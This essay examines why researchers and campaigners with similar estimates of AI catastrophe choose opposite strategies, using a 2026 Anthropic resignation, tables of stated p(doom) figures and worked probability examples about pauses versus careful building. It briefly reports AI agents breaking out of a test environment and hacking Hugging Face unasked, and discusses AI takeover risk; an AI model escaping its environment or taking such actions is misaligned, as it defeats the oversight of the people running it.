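# Why people with similar estimates of AI catastrophe choose opposite strategies

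## People with similar estimates who chose opposite courses

Some of the people who are building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems believe that the technology could kill everyone, and a number of them put the chance at 10% or more. Other people with estimates in the same range campaign for governments to stop the work. A person's stated probability that AI leads to catastrophe is usually called their p(doom). Unless the speaker defines it otherwise, catastrophe here means human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss. What a person should do depends on their p(doom), but also on how much risk they would accept, what other developers would do in the meantime, and whether anyone could make those developers stop.

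In September 2026, two researchers at the same company publicly took opposite courses, though they shared a fear of AI catastrophe and much of the reasoning behind it.

### The exchange at Anthropic

On Tuesday, 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He was 27 and had worked for three years, mostly at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous quantities of data. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes a thread on X in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were “racing straight to self-improving superintelligence”. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task, and a self-improving system does the research that leads to its own successor.

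Coxon explained differently for each company why people who believe this carry on. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, had not absorbed what was at stake. Staff at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this a hubristic gamble that should not start from a private company's Slack, and thought that only extraordinary confidence that no better path existed could justify it. (Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* has nearly the whole thread, in Turkish.) Recent incidents in which AI systems broke out of their tests had made him more hopeful that American laboratories could agree on pace. He was less hopeful about a global race, and wrote that preventing one might take costly steps, such as “a temporary ban on improving model capabilities” (quoted in English in Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob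 Coxon Resign?*).

Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered that Coxon was correct and that AI developers really do believe their technology could kill all humans. He put his own estimate above 10% within the next decade. Anthropic was trying its best, he wrote in the reply that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* prints in full, but it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He kept his job. The estimate was a personal one and concerned future systems; Hubinger called the risk from existing models “low”, according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*

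Hubinger and Coxon agreed on more than the headlines suggested. Hubinger's reply echoes Coxon's sentence about what developers believe, though on the charge of irresponsibility he offered something closer to a defence. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners (*Scoop*, 2026). He also found Anthropic's safety work sincere. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises his interview with the Wall Street Journal, in which he concluded that no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks unless governments intervene or the whole industry slows down together. The two men therefore disagree about whether good intentions inside one competing company are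 enough.

Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that developers continue partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals. He added that many of their staff “desperately want to slow down”, and that he does safety research at Anthropic in the hope of lowering the chance of extinction. Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the board and safety committee of the company Coxon had left a day earlier. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as expecting humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without more robust alignment, in which case “most people could die”. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he took the post to reduce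 that risk.

Press accounts soon combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) said the “whistleblower” had forecast a chance of more than 10% by 2030, and the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) summarised the warning as more than 10% “this decade”. Coxon had named the end of the decade without giving a probability, while Hubinger's probability covered the ten years to 2036.

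Coxon also disclosed no documents or specific misconduct, and journalists, including Forlini (2026) in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, immediately complained about this. The thread is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous the technology is, but better evidence about what people inside these companies think, since two current employees confirmed that part under their own names.

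### The danger and the possible responses

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, maintains a *List of p(doom) values* that defines p(doom) as the probability of very bad outcomes from AI. People most often use the term to mean the probability that AI takes over from humanity. Some also count a virus designed with AI's help that kills much of the population, social collapse after a cyberattack, or a nuclear war that AI sets off. Many give no time span for their estimates.

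Coxon, Hubinger and Marks chiefly have in mind a catastrophe caused by misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. This could happen because developers train a model instead of programming its behaviour directly, and according to Marks the available methods can nudge a model towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, without being asked to. The damage was nowhere near catastrophic, but the fear is that a much more capable system would also disregard what people wanted, and that nobody could then stop it.

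What to do about this is a separate matter, and the proposals range from stopping for good to going as fast as possible.

A permanent ban forbids a class of systems, with no date or test after which work may resume. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, which is close to a permanent ban. A pause stops the training of AI systems above a set level of capability, for a fixed time or until developers meet certain conditions. A coordinated pause binds all the leading developers and the states that host them. PauseAI campaigns for a coordinated pause, and Coxon's temporary ban would have to be similar to prevent a global race.

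Under a conditional pause, a developer keeps training but commits to stop if a stated danger sign appears or if others also stop. Such a stop might look something like what happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated what their models had done during tests of hacking ability. Nolan notes that both were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time.

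Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models of their time) signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, they wrote that industry and government may need the option of buying time, and that competition makes it hard for any company to do this alone. They did not promise to slow down. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, would go much further and delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026), though pacing over that long a period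 differs little from a pause.

Coxon says his former colleagues chose careful building. A developer following this course stays at the frontier, tries to be safer than its rivals would be in its place, and hopes this leads to a better outcome than its absence would. Acceleration means building as fast as possible, either for the benefits or to beat a rival country. President Trump believes the winner of the AI race will gain a major advantage, and he has said that the predicted deaths “won't happen”. His position is easy to understand because he rejects the high estimates.

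Some people combine these courses. Amodei runs a frontier developer and published an essay in September 2026 urging the industry to slow down. Marks works for him and signed the letter.

### Ten people, their numbers and their strategies

Amodei gave his best-known estimate, 25%, in Washington in September 2025. He said that he hated the term p(doom) and put the chance of things going “really, really well” at 75%, as Axios reported in *Amodei on AI*. The same report puts the estimate of Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, as high as 20%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, recorded his estimate for a series of video testimonials collected by the nonprofit Palisade Research and described in a Reuters story in The Standard. Joe Carlsmith put the risk in double digits when he left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, where he helps to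 design Claude's character. He explains the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

People outside the AI companies give similar estimates, at least at the lower end. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was a reasonable figure and that “nobody knows how to estimate it”, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Alex Turner resigned from DeepMind because he thought its contract with the Pentagon lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He gave an estimate of 25% in an August 2026 interview with Shapira, *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, and one in three in October, according to RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next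 Decade* (2026).

Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, served as chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and then co-founded Resolution, an organisation for alignment research. He had long given his estimate as “10 to 90%” because he did not trust himself to be more exact within that range, but he eventually decided that the honest thing was to give the midpoint, 50%. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* includes his explanation in Russian. In August 2026, he told 80,000 Hours that the right moment to slow down was “now”.

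| Person | Stated number | Date | Wording | Strategy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 25% | September 2025 | “There's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly” | Careful building; calls for pacing | Axios |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | Reported September 2025 | “Most likely it'll be good” (July 2025) | Builds frontier AI; backed the call to slow the pace | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10%, within a decade | September 2026 | “I personally think it is >10% within the next decade” | Alignment research at Anthropic | Axios |
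| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | September 2026 | “ridiculously high” | Research at DeepMind | The Standard |
| Joe Carlsmith | Double digits | November 2025 | No exact figure | Joined Anthropic to work on Claude's character | Carlsmith |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10%, within a decade | September 2026 | “doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate” | Warns the public and urges caution | International Business Times |
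| Alex Turner | One in three, within a decade | October 2026 | Paraphrase only: AI kills humanity | Left DeepMind over a military contract | RadarOnline |
| Joep Meindertsma | 40% | Undated | “The remaining 60% consists largely of "we can pause"” | Founded PauseAI; campaigns for a pause | PauseAI |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | 2026 | Paraphrase of a translation: everyone dies because of superintelligence | Wants a slowdown now; alignment research outside the companies | Glavred |
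| Jacob Coxon | None | September 2026 | “could kill us all by the end of the decade” | Resigned; wants a coordinated slowdown, perhaps a temporary ban | Nolan |

The builders in this comparison gave lower estimates, between 10% and 25%, while Meindertsma, the only pause-campaign founder included, gave 40%. There is no estimate for Coxon, whose break with Anthropic is the clearest case. Meindertsma's estimate is still fairly close to Amodei's 25%, and the difference hardly explains why one man runs a frontier developer and the other wants to stop such companies' training runs.

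Many of the best-known advocates of a halt are a different case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, declines to soften his view with a percentage. The title of the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states what he thinks will happen if developers build superhuman AI with present methods. Soares puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 50% and calls on governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI, as International Business Times reported in *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*. Anyone who believes that needs few further premises to want a halt, and Irving, at 50%, is nearly in the same position. The choice of strategy is harder to explain among people with estimates of 10% to 40%, some of whom work at Anthropic while others protest outside it. PauseAI's appeal does not depend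 on the exact figure. “However high your p(doom) is”, its list concludes, the companies should not be allowed to gamble.

### What could account for the split

One possible explanation is that the estimates are not comparable. Amodei's 25% is for things going very badly, Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years, and Meindertsma's 40% already allows for the chance that the world pauses. If these differences explain the opposite strategies, the estimates of builders and campaigners would be further apart if they all answered the same question.

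People with similar estimates may differ in how much risk they would accept and in return for what. Axios points out that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Amodei, however, sees a 75% chance of a very good outcome. Musk has said that even if the outcome were bad he would “at least like to be alive to see it happen”, a reason few people outside the industry would give. Whose lives are at stake also matters. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones deciding, and she compared the executives to bankers before the 2008 crash.

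The choice may depend heavily on what each person thinks would happen without them. If someone expects the total risk to be 20% whether or not Anthropic exists, that 20% is no argument against working there. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the change in total risk that one actor's participation causes. Marks hopes that his own contribution is negative, meaning that it lowers the risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, thinks that senior people at the laboratories have “convinced themselves that they are the good guys” and have also persuaded themselves that stopping alone would make matters worse. Coxon meant to add a voice, though he conceded that his own departure would not slow the race, according to Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. A person may believe that others would build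 the same thing anyway without believing that a careful developer can improve the result much, or the reverse.

The case for not building depends on whether a slowdown is possible and whether it would help. Irving thinks the consent of fewer than ten people would be enough for a slowdown, while Coxon doubts that the world is on course to prevent a global race. Even a pause that everyone observed might not help. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope that more powerful models will work out how to make later models safe, and on that view a long pause would delay the safety research it was meant to allow time for. Researchers who disagree about this could give the same estimates of catastrophe and still want opposite strategies.

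Finally, the stated estimates may do little to guide anyone's conduct. Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing in September 2026, at a value that could approach $2 trillion, and critics took the warnings for advertising. Véliz suspects that some speakers' warnings are at least partly that. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which counts against that reading in his case, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. But even a sincere estimate guides action only if changing it would change what its holder does. It is not obvious that Amodei would act differently if his estimate were 15% instead of 25%, or that Meindertsma would close PauseAI if his were 25% instead of 40%. Turner's public estimate rose from 25% to one in three within a few months, but he had already left DeepMind by then, for a different reason.

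## Whether the stated numbers measure the same thing

In the week of Coxon's resignation, Axios listed Hubinger's estimate beside 10–20% from Hinton, up to 20% from Musk and 25% from Amodei, and said that influential people had echoed Hubinger's position for years. These estimates refer to different outcomes and deadlines, although listing them together makes them look like answers to the same question. Hinton's 10–20% is also, by his own account, lower than what he personally believes.

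Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, borrows a test for forecasts from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that many expert forecasters are very vague and are rarely held accountable for it. To fix this, Tetlock tied each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline. Many p(doom) figures lack one or the other. To compare two figures, a reader also needs to know what course of events each speaker assumes, and whether each number is the speaker's own judgement or combines it with other people's.

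### Which outcome

Hubinger's estimate is for literal extinction. His colleague Marks, writing the same night, already used a wider category: “human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)”.

Amodei's 25% may cover a still wider range of outcomes. The interviewer had asked for his p(doom), which Axios explained as the probability that things go wrong with AI, and specifically that it destroys humanity. Amodei gave the chance of things going “really, really badly”, which could cover much more than extinction. His 25% could include a future in which people permanently lose control of AI but survive, while Hubinger's estimate could not. Amodei's probability of extinction might therefore be anything up to 25%. He gave the remaining 75% to things going “really, really well”, which leaves no probability for a mediocre future, so he seems to have been roughly sorting futures into good and bad rather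 than estimating the probability of one defined event.

The same people can give very different estimates depending on which outcome they are asked about. PauseAI's list cites a Forecasting Research Institute study in which domain experts put existential risk from AI at 3% and the risk of an AI catastrophe at 12%.

In 2023, Paul Christiano said on a podcast that there was perhaps a 10 to 20% chance that AI takes over and leaves a large part of humanity dead. The headline of Al-Sibai's article, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, gave only the top of that range and replaced the outcome with a vaguer one. Christiano soon published a breakdown of his views, largely because people had misread the numbers he gave on the podcast. He defined takeover as a world governed by AI systems that don't share human values or care much about helping people, and powerful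 AI as AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate in 2023 | How he arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build, 7% from later systems that AI builds |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through a takeover, 9% through other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths from other causes, 15% other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia |

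A journalist could have accurately quoted Christiano at 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%. The lowest figure is close to Hubinger's, and the highest is above Meindertsma's 40%. None of them is a probability of extinction, because Christiano used "most humans" to mean more than half. If catastrophe means extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss, the figure to use is 46%, though he attributed some of that to what people might do to one another while technology was changing very fast, rather than to AI itself.

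He also suggested treating his percentages as having half a significant figure, since he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% another. If other people's estimates vary as much, the difference between Amodei's 25% and Meindertsma's 40% is about as large as the day-to-day variation in one person's estimate.

### Over what time

Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. Hinton's 10–20% is often quoted without a time limit, but The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* reports it as the chance of extinction within three decades. If the risk were the same in every decade, 10% over thirty years would be about 3.5% per decade, and 20% would be about 7%. On that reading, their estimates are further apart than the press lists suggest.

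The assumption of a constant risk is doubtful, however. People who fear superintelligence generally expect the danger to be concentrated around the years when AI takes over AI research, so most of a thirty-year risk could fall in the first ten years. Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), for example, puts the risk of losing control of AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. A steady 4% a year would add up to only about 11.5% over three years. To reach 15%, the risk in the second and third years must average about 6% a year.

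Some forecasts have both a defined outcome and a date. Harford describes a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which Tetlock takes part and AI systems do the forecasting. Their forecast chance that AI kills roughly a billion people is less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, so the later deadline raises the upper limit tenfold. Different definitions cannot explain the gap between these forecasts and Hubinger's, which reflects a real disagreement about how dangerous AI is. The 2050 forecast allows more than twice his ten years and requires far fewer deaths, yet it is less than half of his minimum.

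Amodei's 25% and Meindertsma's 40% have no stated deadline, so the obvious reading is that they cover however long it takes for the outcome to be settled.

### Under what conditions

An estimate can also differ in what it takes for granted. A conditional estimate gives the probability of catastrophe if events take a stated course, for example if nobody pauses. An unconditional estimate averages over everything that might happen, including a pause. Let q be the chance that the world pauses, P the risk of catastrophe if it does, and N the risk if it does not. The unconditional estimate p is then

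p = qP + (1 − q)N

Suppose two people both state 40%, and both think a pause would remove the danger completely, so P is zero. The first thinks a pause has a 50% chance of happening. All of her 40% has to come from the half of possible futures in which development continues, so her N is 40% divided by 0.5, or 80%. The second thinks a pause has a 2% chance, so his N is 40% divided by 0.98, or about 41%. She thinks continuing without a pause is about twice as dangerous as he thinks it is, but you can't tell this from their shared estimate.

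Meindertsma seems to resemble the first person. According to PauseAI's list, the 60% left over from his estimate "consists largely of 'we can pause'". If "largely" means at least half, at least 30 of the 60 points come from futures with a pause. Assuming again that a pause removes the danger, his N is at least 40 divided by 70, or 57%, and it would reach 100% if pausing were the only way to survive. These figures would be lower if a pause left some risk. For instance, with q at 50% and P at 10%, an overall estimate of 40% implies an N of 70% instead of 80%.

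A campaigner's p(doom) can therefore change over time even if the campaigner learns nothing new about the technology. If governments rejected a pause tomorrow, Meindertsma's unconditional estimate should rise from 40% towards his N. If PauseAI's campaign went well, the estimate should fall.

Estimates can also depend on conditions other than a pause, such as how hard people try to prevent a takeover. When readers questioned Christiano about his 2023 figures, he said they took into account people doing their best to prevent one. On that basis, he put the chance that systems built by humans take over at 15%, compared with about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it. One reader thought disaster was at least 95% likely if society failed to respond effectively. Christiano considered the gap between 50% and 95% a real disagreement about how hard the technical problem is. But he admitted that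 "no effort" was hard to define, since it is difficult to say where a company's ordinary precautions end and a policy begins. The reader had also meant a slightly different condition, in which people try but their efforts fall short.

The same difficulty arose in November 2026, when Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible, and hoped that the true risk was lower because governments might slow it down. In September he had put the risk over the same three years at 15%, averaged over whatever governments and companies might do. The assumption about speed probably explains much of the difference, but he had also changed his mind somewhat. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) lists among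 his reasons the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

Some reports then dropped the conditions and the time frames. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, opens by saying that the odds of averting a takeover “over the next year or so” may be no better than a coin toss. Christiano had given even odds over three years, for the fastest course of development. For a single year, he gave “maybe 20 percent”, also quoted in Wilkins's article, as the chance of a much broader event, in which misaligned AI stops people from living normally because they are dead, enslaved or suffering collateral damage. He also said on a podcast that the one-year risk of a takeover looked “more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk”. Constantin's headline reports this as “about 10%”, but Christiano was comparing orders of magnitude,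 and on a logarithmic scale even the 4% he had given in September is closer to 10% than to 1%. He added that the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions.

### Whose evidence the number counts

Two people who agree on the event, the deadline and the conditions may still treat other people's opinions differently. One may give an independent estimate, based only on their own reading of the arguments and evidence, while the other gives an all-things-considered estimate, adjusted because other well-informed people have reached different conclusions.

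Hinton has given both his own estimate and one adjusted for other people's opinions. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him as saying in 2024 that he actually thinks the existential risk is "more than 50 percent". He said he doesn't usually give that figure because other people think the risk is smaller, and a plausible figure that takes into account the opinions of everybody he knows is more like 10 to 20%.

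Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable. This is weaker evidence of what he thinks, because someone who privately believes 50% could sincerely say the same. He has also dismissed all such probabilities as wild guesses from gut feeling, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

The two kinds of estimate are equally honest. In an online debate about pausing AI, one participant gave 77% as the all-things-considered view he would bet on and 89% as his private view. He thought people should report their private figures, because otherwise those who adjust towards one another's opinions count the same opinions twice. If nine of ten researchers privately believe the risk is 10%, and the tenth, who has noticed something alarming, believes it is 60%, the average is 15%. If each then moves halfway towards the average before speaking in public,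 nine say 12.5% and one says 37.5%. The average is still 15%, but the researchers now appear to agree much more closely, and a reader may mistake their estimates for ten separate confirmations that the risk is moderate.

Many people who work on AI safety know one another and have argued about these probabilities for years. Some of the clustering between 10% and 25% may therefore come from deference, and the estimates they would give without it could be much further apart. It is hard to tell how many of them adjust their estimates toward other people's views, as Hinton does, partly because they use the same term differently. Christiano has used "all-things-considered" to mean that an estimate allows for efforts at prevention, while the participant in the pause debate used it to mean that he had given weight to other people's views. Christiano also described his September 2026 estimates of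 4% and 15% as all-things-considered, and he may have meant either or both.

### What remains once the definitions match

Matching the definitions resolves most of the puzzle for Amodei and Meindertsma, whose estimates looked fairly close in the opening table. Suppose a pause would remove the danger and Amodei gives it a 10% chance of happening. His 25% then implies a risk of about 28% without a pause, while Meindertsma's 40% implies at least 57%, so the gap between them grows from 15 points to about 30. Amodei's 25% may also include bad futures in which humanity survives and keeps control, which Meindertsma's 40% may not. Leaving those out would widen the gap further. Amodei's view of a pause is a guess here, but he would have to give one a chance of about 56% for his risk without a pause to reach 57%. The two men therefore probably disagree about how dangerous it is to carry on, and that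 alone could take them some way towards opposite strategies.

Several of the other estimates are too loosely worded to compare. Musk's "up to 20%", Nanda's "at least 10%" and Carlsmith's "double digits" each lack a stated outcome, a deadline or both. Irving's 50% is for the death of everyone, the same outcome as in Hubinger's estimate, but it has no deadline.

Hubinger's and Turner's estimates remain comparable. Both are about AI killing humanity within a decade, and Hubinger's "above 10%" is consistent with Turner's one in three. Hubinger stayed at his company and Turner left his, but Turner left over a military contract, so we can learn little from comparing them about the choice of whether to build AI. Hubinger's and Hinton's estimates are also comparable, at about 10% within a decade, though Hinton's private figure may be several times higher. Hubinger works at a frontier developer, while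 Hinton left Google in 2023 and now warns the public.

The best comparison is still between Hubinger and Coxon, even though Coxon gave no number. Both were talking about the death of all humans, one by the end of the decade and the other within ten years. Both had worked at Anthropic, with access to much the same evidence. Coxon's private estimate may be far higher than Hubinger's, but nothing either man wrote suggests that they meant different things by the danger, and they still disagreed about whether to stay at the company.

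## How one probability can support opposite choices

A doctor who knows only that a patient has a 20% chance of dying cannot decide whether to operate. She needs to know the chance of death with the operation and the chance without it. Similarly, choosing a strategy on AI requires estimating how each option would change p(doom). Hubinger and Coxon could have agreed on the exact probability that AI kills everyone and still disagreed about whether staying at Anthropic would raise or lower it.

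A p(doom) is a level of risk, but the choice between strategies depends on how much each option would change it. A 20% risk therefore isn't enough to conclude either that developers must stop or that careful people must build the technology first.

People can also reject the strategy their estimate seems to suggest, because their choice depends on how much they think the strategy would change the risk. A commenter on *Seth Herd's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, complained that readers there sometimes treat p(doom) as the main or only reason for or against strong government involvement. The commenter pointed out that someone with a low or moderate estimate might still want governments to step in, because ending the race between developers could lower the risk further. Someone at 90% who thinks a pause would leave the risk at 90% has no reason to campaign for one.

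### Two people who both say 20%

In a hypothetical example, two people put the risk of AI catastrophe at 20%, and they mean the same outcome and the same deadline. Each could found either a careful AI company or a campaign for a coordinated pause, and the 20% is the risk if they do neither. Leaving AI's benefits aside, each wants only to reduce that risk.

As before, q is the chance of a pause, P the risk with one and N the risk without one.

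| | The builder | The campaigner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pause (q) | 2% | 20% |
| Risk with a pause (P) | 15% | 4% |
| Risk without a pause (N) | 20.1% | 24% |
| Overall risk | 20% | 20% |
| Effect of a campaign on q | Raises it by 1 point | Raises it by 5 points |
| Effect of one more careful company on N | Lowers it by 1 point | Raises it by 1 point |
| Overall risk after founding a campaign | 19.95% | 19% |
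| Overall risk after founding a company | 19.02% | 20.8% |

The builder thinks a pause is unlikely and would not help much. She gives it a 2% chance and puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% with a pause and 20.1% without one, so her overall risk is about 20% (0.02 × 15% + 0.98 × 20.1%). The campaigner thinks a pause is a real possibility and would remove most of the danger, but he sees more danger than she does in continuing without one. He gives a pause a 20% chance and puts the risk at 4% with a pause and 24% without one, so his overall risk is also 20% (0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 24%).

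A campaign raises q, the probability of a pause. This lowers the overall risk by the increase in q multiplied by the difference between N, the risk without a pause, and P, the risk with one. The builder estimates that a campaign would raise q by 1 point and that a pause would cut the risk by 5.1 points, so the campaign would lower the overall risk by about 0.05 points. The campaigner's estimates are 5 points and 20 points, which give a reduction of 1 point.

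A company changes N, which matters only if no pause happens. The builder thinks a company would lower N by 1 point and sees a 98% chance of no pause, so she expects the overall risk to fall by 0.98 points. That makes a company about nineteen times as useful to her as a campaign. The campaigner thinks a company would raise N by 1 point and sees an 80% chance of no pause, so he expects the overall risk to rise by 0.8 points.

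So she builds and he campaigns, and each expects to bring the risk down to about 19%. They disagree about what a pause would achieve, how far a campaign could move governments, and how another company would affect the race. Both are consistent, and they may be equally brave and care equally about other people's lives.

The effects in the example are probably too large, since few organisations could change the world's risk by a full percentage point. If catastrophe means that everyone dies, one point equals about 80 million expected deaths. A single employee or volunteer would contribute only a small part of an organisation's effect. But dividing all the effects by a thousand would not change either choice.

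### Which disagreements reverse the choice

Suppose each person now adopts one of the other's beliefs and keeps the rest. The next table shows how much each option would then change overall risk, in percentage points, so the option with the lowest number is best.

| Belief taken from the other person | Builder founds company | Builder founds campaign | Campaigner founds company | Campaigner founds campaign |
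|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.98 | −0.05 | +0.80 | −1.00 |
| Chance of a pause (q) | −0.80 | −0.05 | +0.98 | −1.00 |
| Risk with a pause (P) | −0.98 | −0.16 | +0.80 | −0.45 |
| Risk without a pause (N) | −0.98 | −0.09 | +0.80 | −0.81 |
| Effect of a campaign on q | −0.98 | −0.26 | +0.80 | −0.20 |
| Effect of a company on N | +0.98 | −0.05 | −0.80 | −1.00 |

Only one of these ten changes reverses a choice. The builder would keep building if she thought a pause was ten times as likely, or that a campaign would be five times as effective. She would switch to campaigning if she came to believe that one more company raises N. She would also switch if she thought her company would help by less than about 0.05 points, because her campaign could then achieve more than her company.

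The campaigner is harder to persuade. Even if he accepted that a careful company would lower N by a point, he would expect to gain 0.8 points by founding one and 1 point by campaigning. He would also need to have less confidence in the campaign or in the pause. For instance, if he thought a campaign would add only 1 point to q, he would expect it to gain only 0.2 points and would found the company instead.

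The belief that reverses the builder's choice does not affect her p(doom). Her 20% comes from q, P and N, and she judges separately what she could change through a company or a campaign. If she adopted the campaigner's N, her p(doom) would rise to almost 24% and she would carry on as before. If she adopted his view of careful companies, her p(doom) would stay at 20%, but she would leave to campaign. A journalist who tracked only her stated probability would report a change in her views in the first case and none in the second, even though only the second changed her strategy.

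The chance of a pause also matters less than one might expect, because the case for campaigning in this example depends on how far a campaign can raise that chance, whatever its starting level. People often say they don't campaign for a pause because it will never happen, and in practice the starting chance probably does affect how much a campaign can add. One organisation is unlikely to add 5 points if governments are nowhere near agreeing to a pause, but a modest push might if they are already close. A real change of mind about politics would therefore change several of these numbers together.

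People have long disagreed about whether a careful company lowers the risk. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists successful but careful AI projects among four kinds of helpful intervention, but acknowledges that much of its audience assumes such projects do more harm than good. The answer depends partly on how hard the technical problem is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but within reach of its approach, while to someone who thinks they are much harder than that, the outlook is grim whoever builds the technology. If they are that hard, a careful company can do little to lower N in the example, and it may still raise N by adding to the competition.

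An AI company's belief that it is a good influence is also hard to check, and it is flattering. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) compares the case for letting careful companies build first with an openly nationalist case for winning the race. He finds that both rest on the same reasoning, which is that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it before the bad guys do. This similarity doesn't prove any particular company wrong, but several rivals can each believe that their presence lowers the risk, and if their competition speeds everyone up, most of them are mistaken.

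### When stopping changes both sides of the sum

The example assumes that campaigning changes only q and building changes only N. Some of the actions people argue about change both. If a careful company publicly stops work, for example, it may persuade governments to take a pause seriously, but it may also leave development to less careful rivals.

In the autumn of 2026, the writer Scott Alexander based an argument on this against a position he named SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), which holds that careful companies and their employees should stop work whatever their competitors do. Mowshowitz summarises the argument, then rejects it, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander calls working for a global pause Plan A, and everything else Plan C. He prefers Plan A but thinks it will probably fail, and he expects many of the futures in which humanity survives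 to come from Plan C. He argues that many acts that make Plan A more likely, including unilateral stopping, also make Plan C more dangerous.

The two people in the example show when Alexander would be right. Suppose a careful company stops, which raises N by 1 point and raises q by as much as each of them expects from a campaign. On the builder's other assumptions, the overall risk rises from 20% to about 20.9%. On the campaigner's, it falls to 19.75%, even though he now accepts that the company's absence makes an unpaused race more dangerous. Alexander's warning is therefore decisive if the builder's beliefs are correct, but it isn't enough to change the campaigner's conclusion.

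In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the proposal. Irving describes a company that halts its research into more capable models on terms it sets itself, and moves the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. If other companies don't follow, it resumes training. Such a company would have some chance of raising q, and because its absence could be temporary, N might rise by less than if it left for good.

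Alexander's defenders might answer that a company could simply promise to pause if its rivals do, and give up nothing in the meantime. Irving doubts that such a promise is always easier to obtain. The company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and why, which companies tend not to do. Whoever is right, a person who considers only carrying on or shutting down for good may choose to carry on because they overlooked a better option.

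### Christiano's estimates for different courses of events

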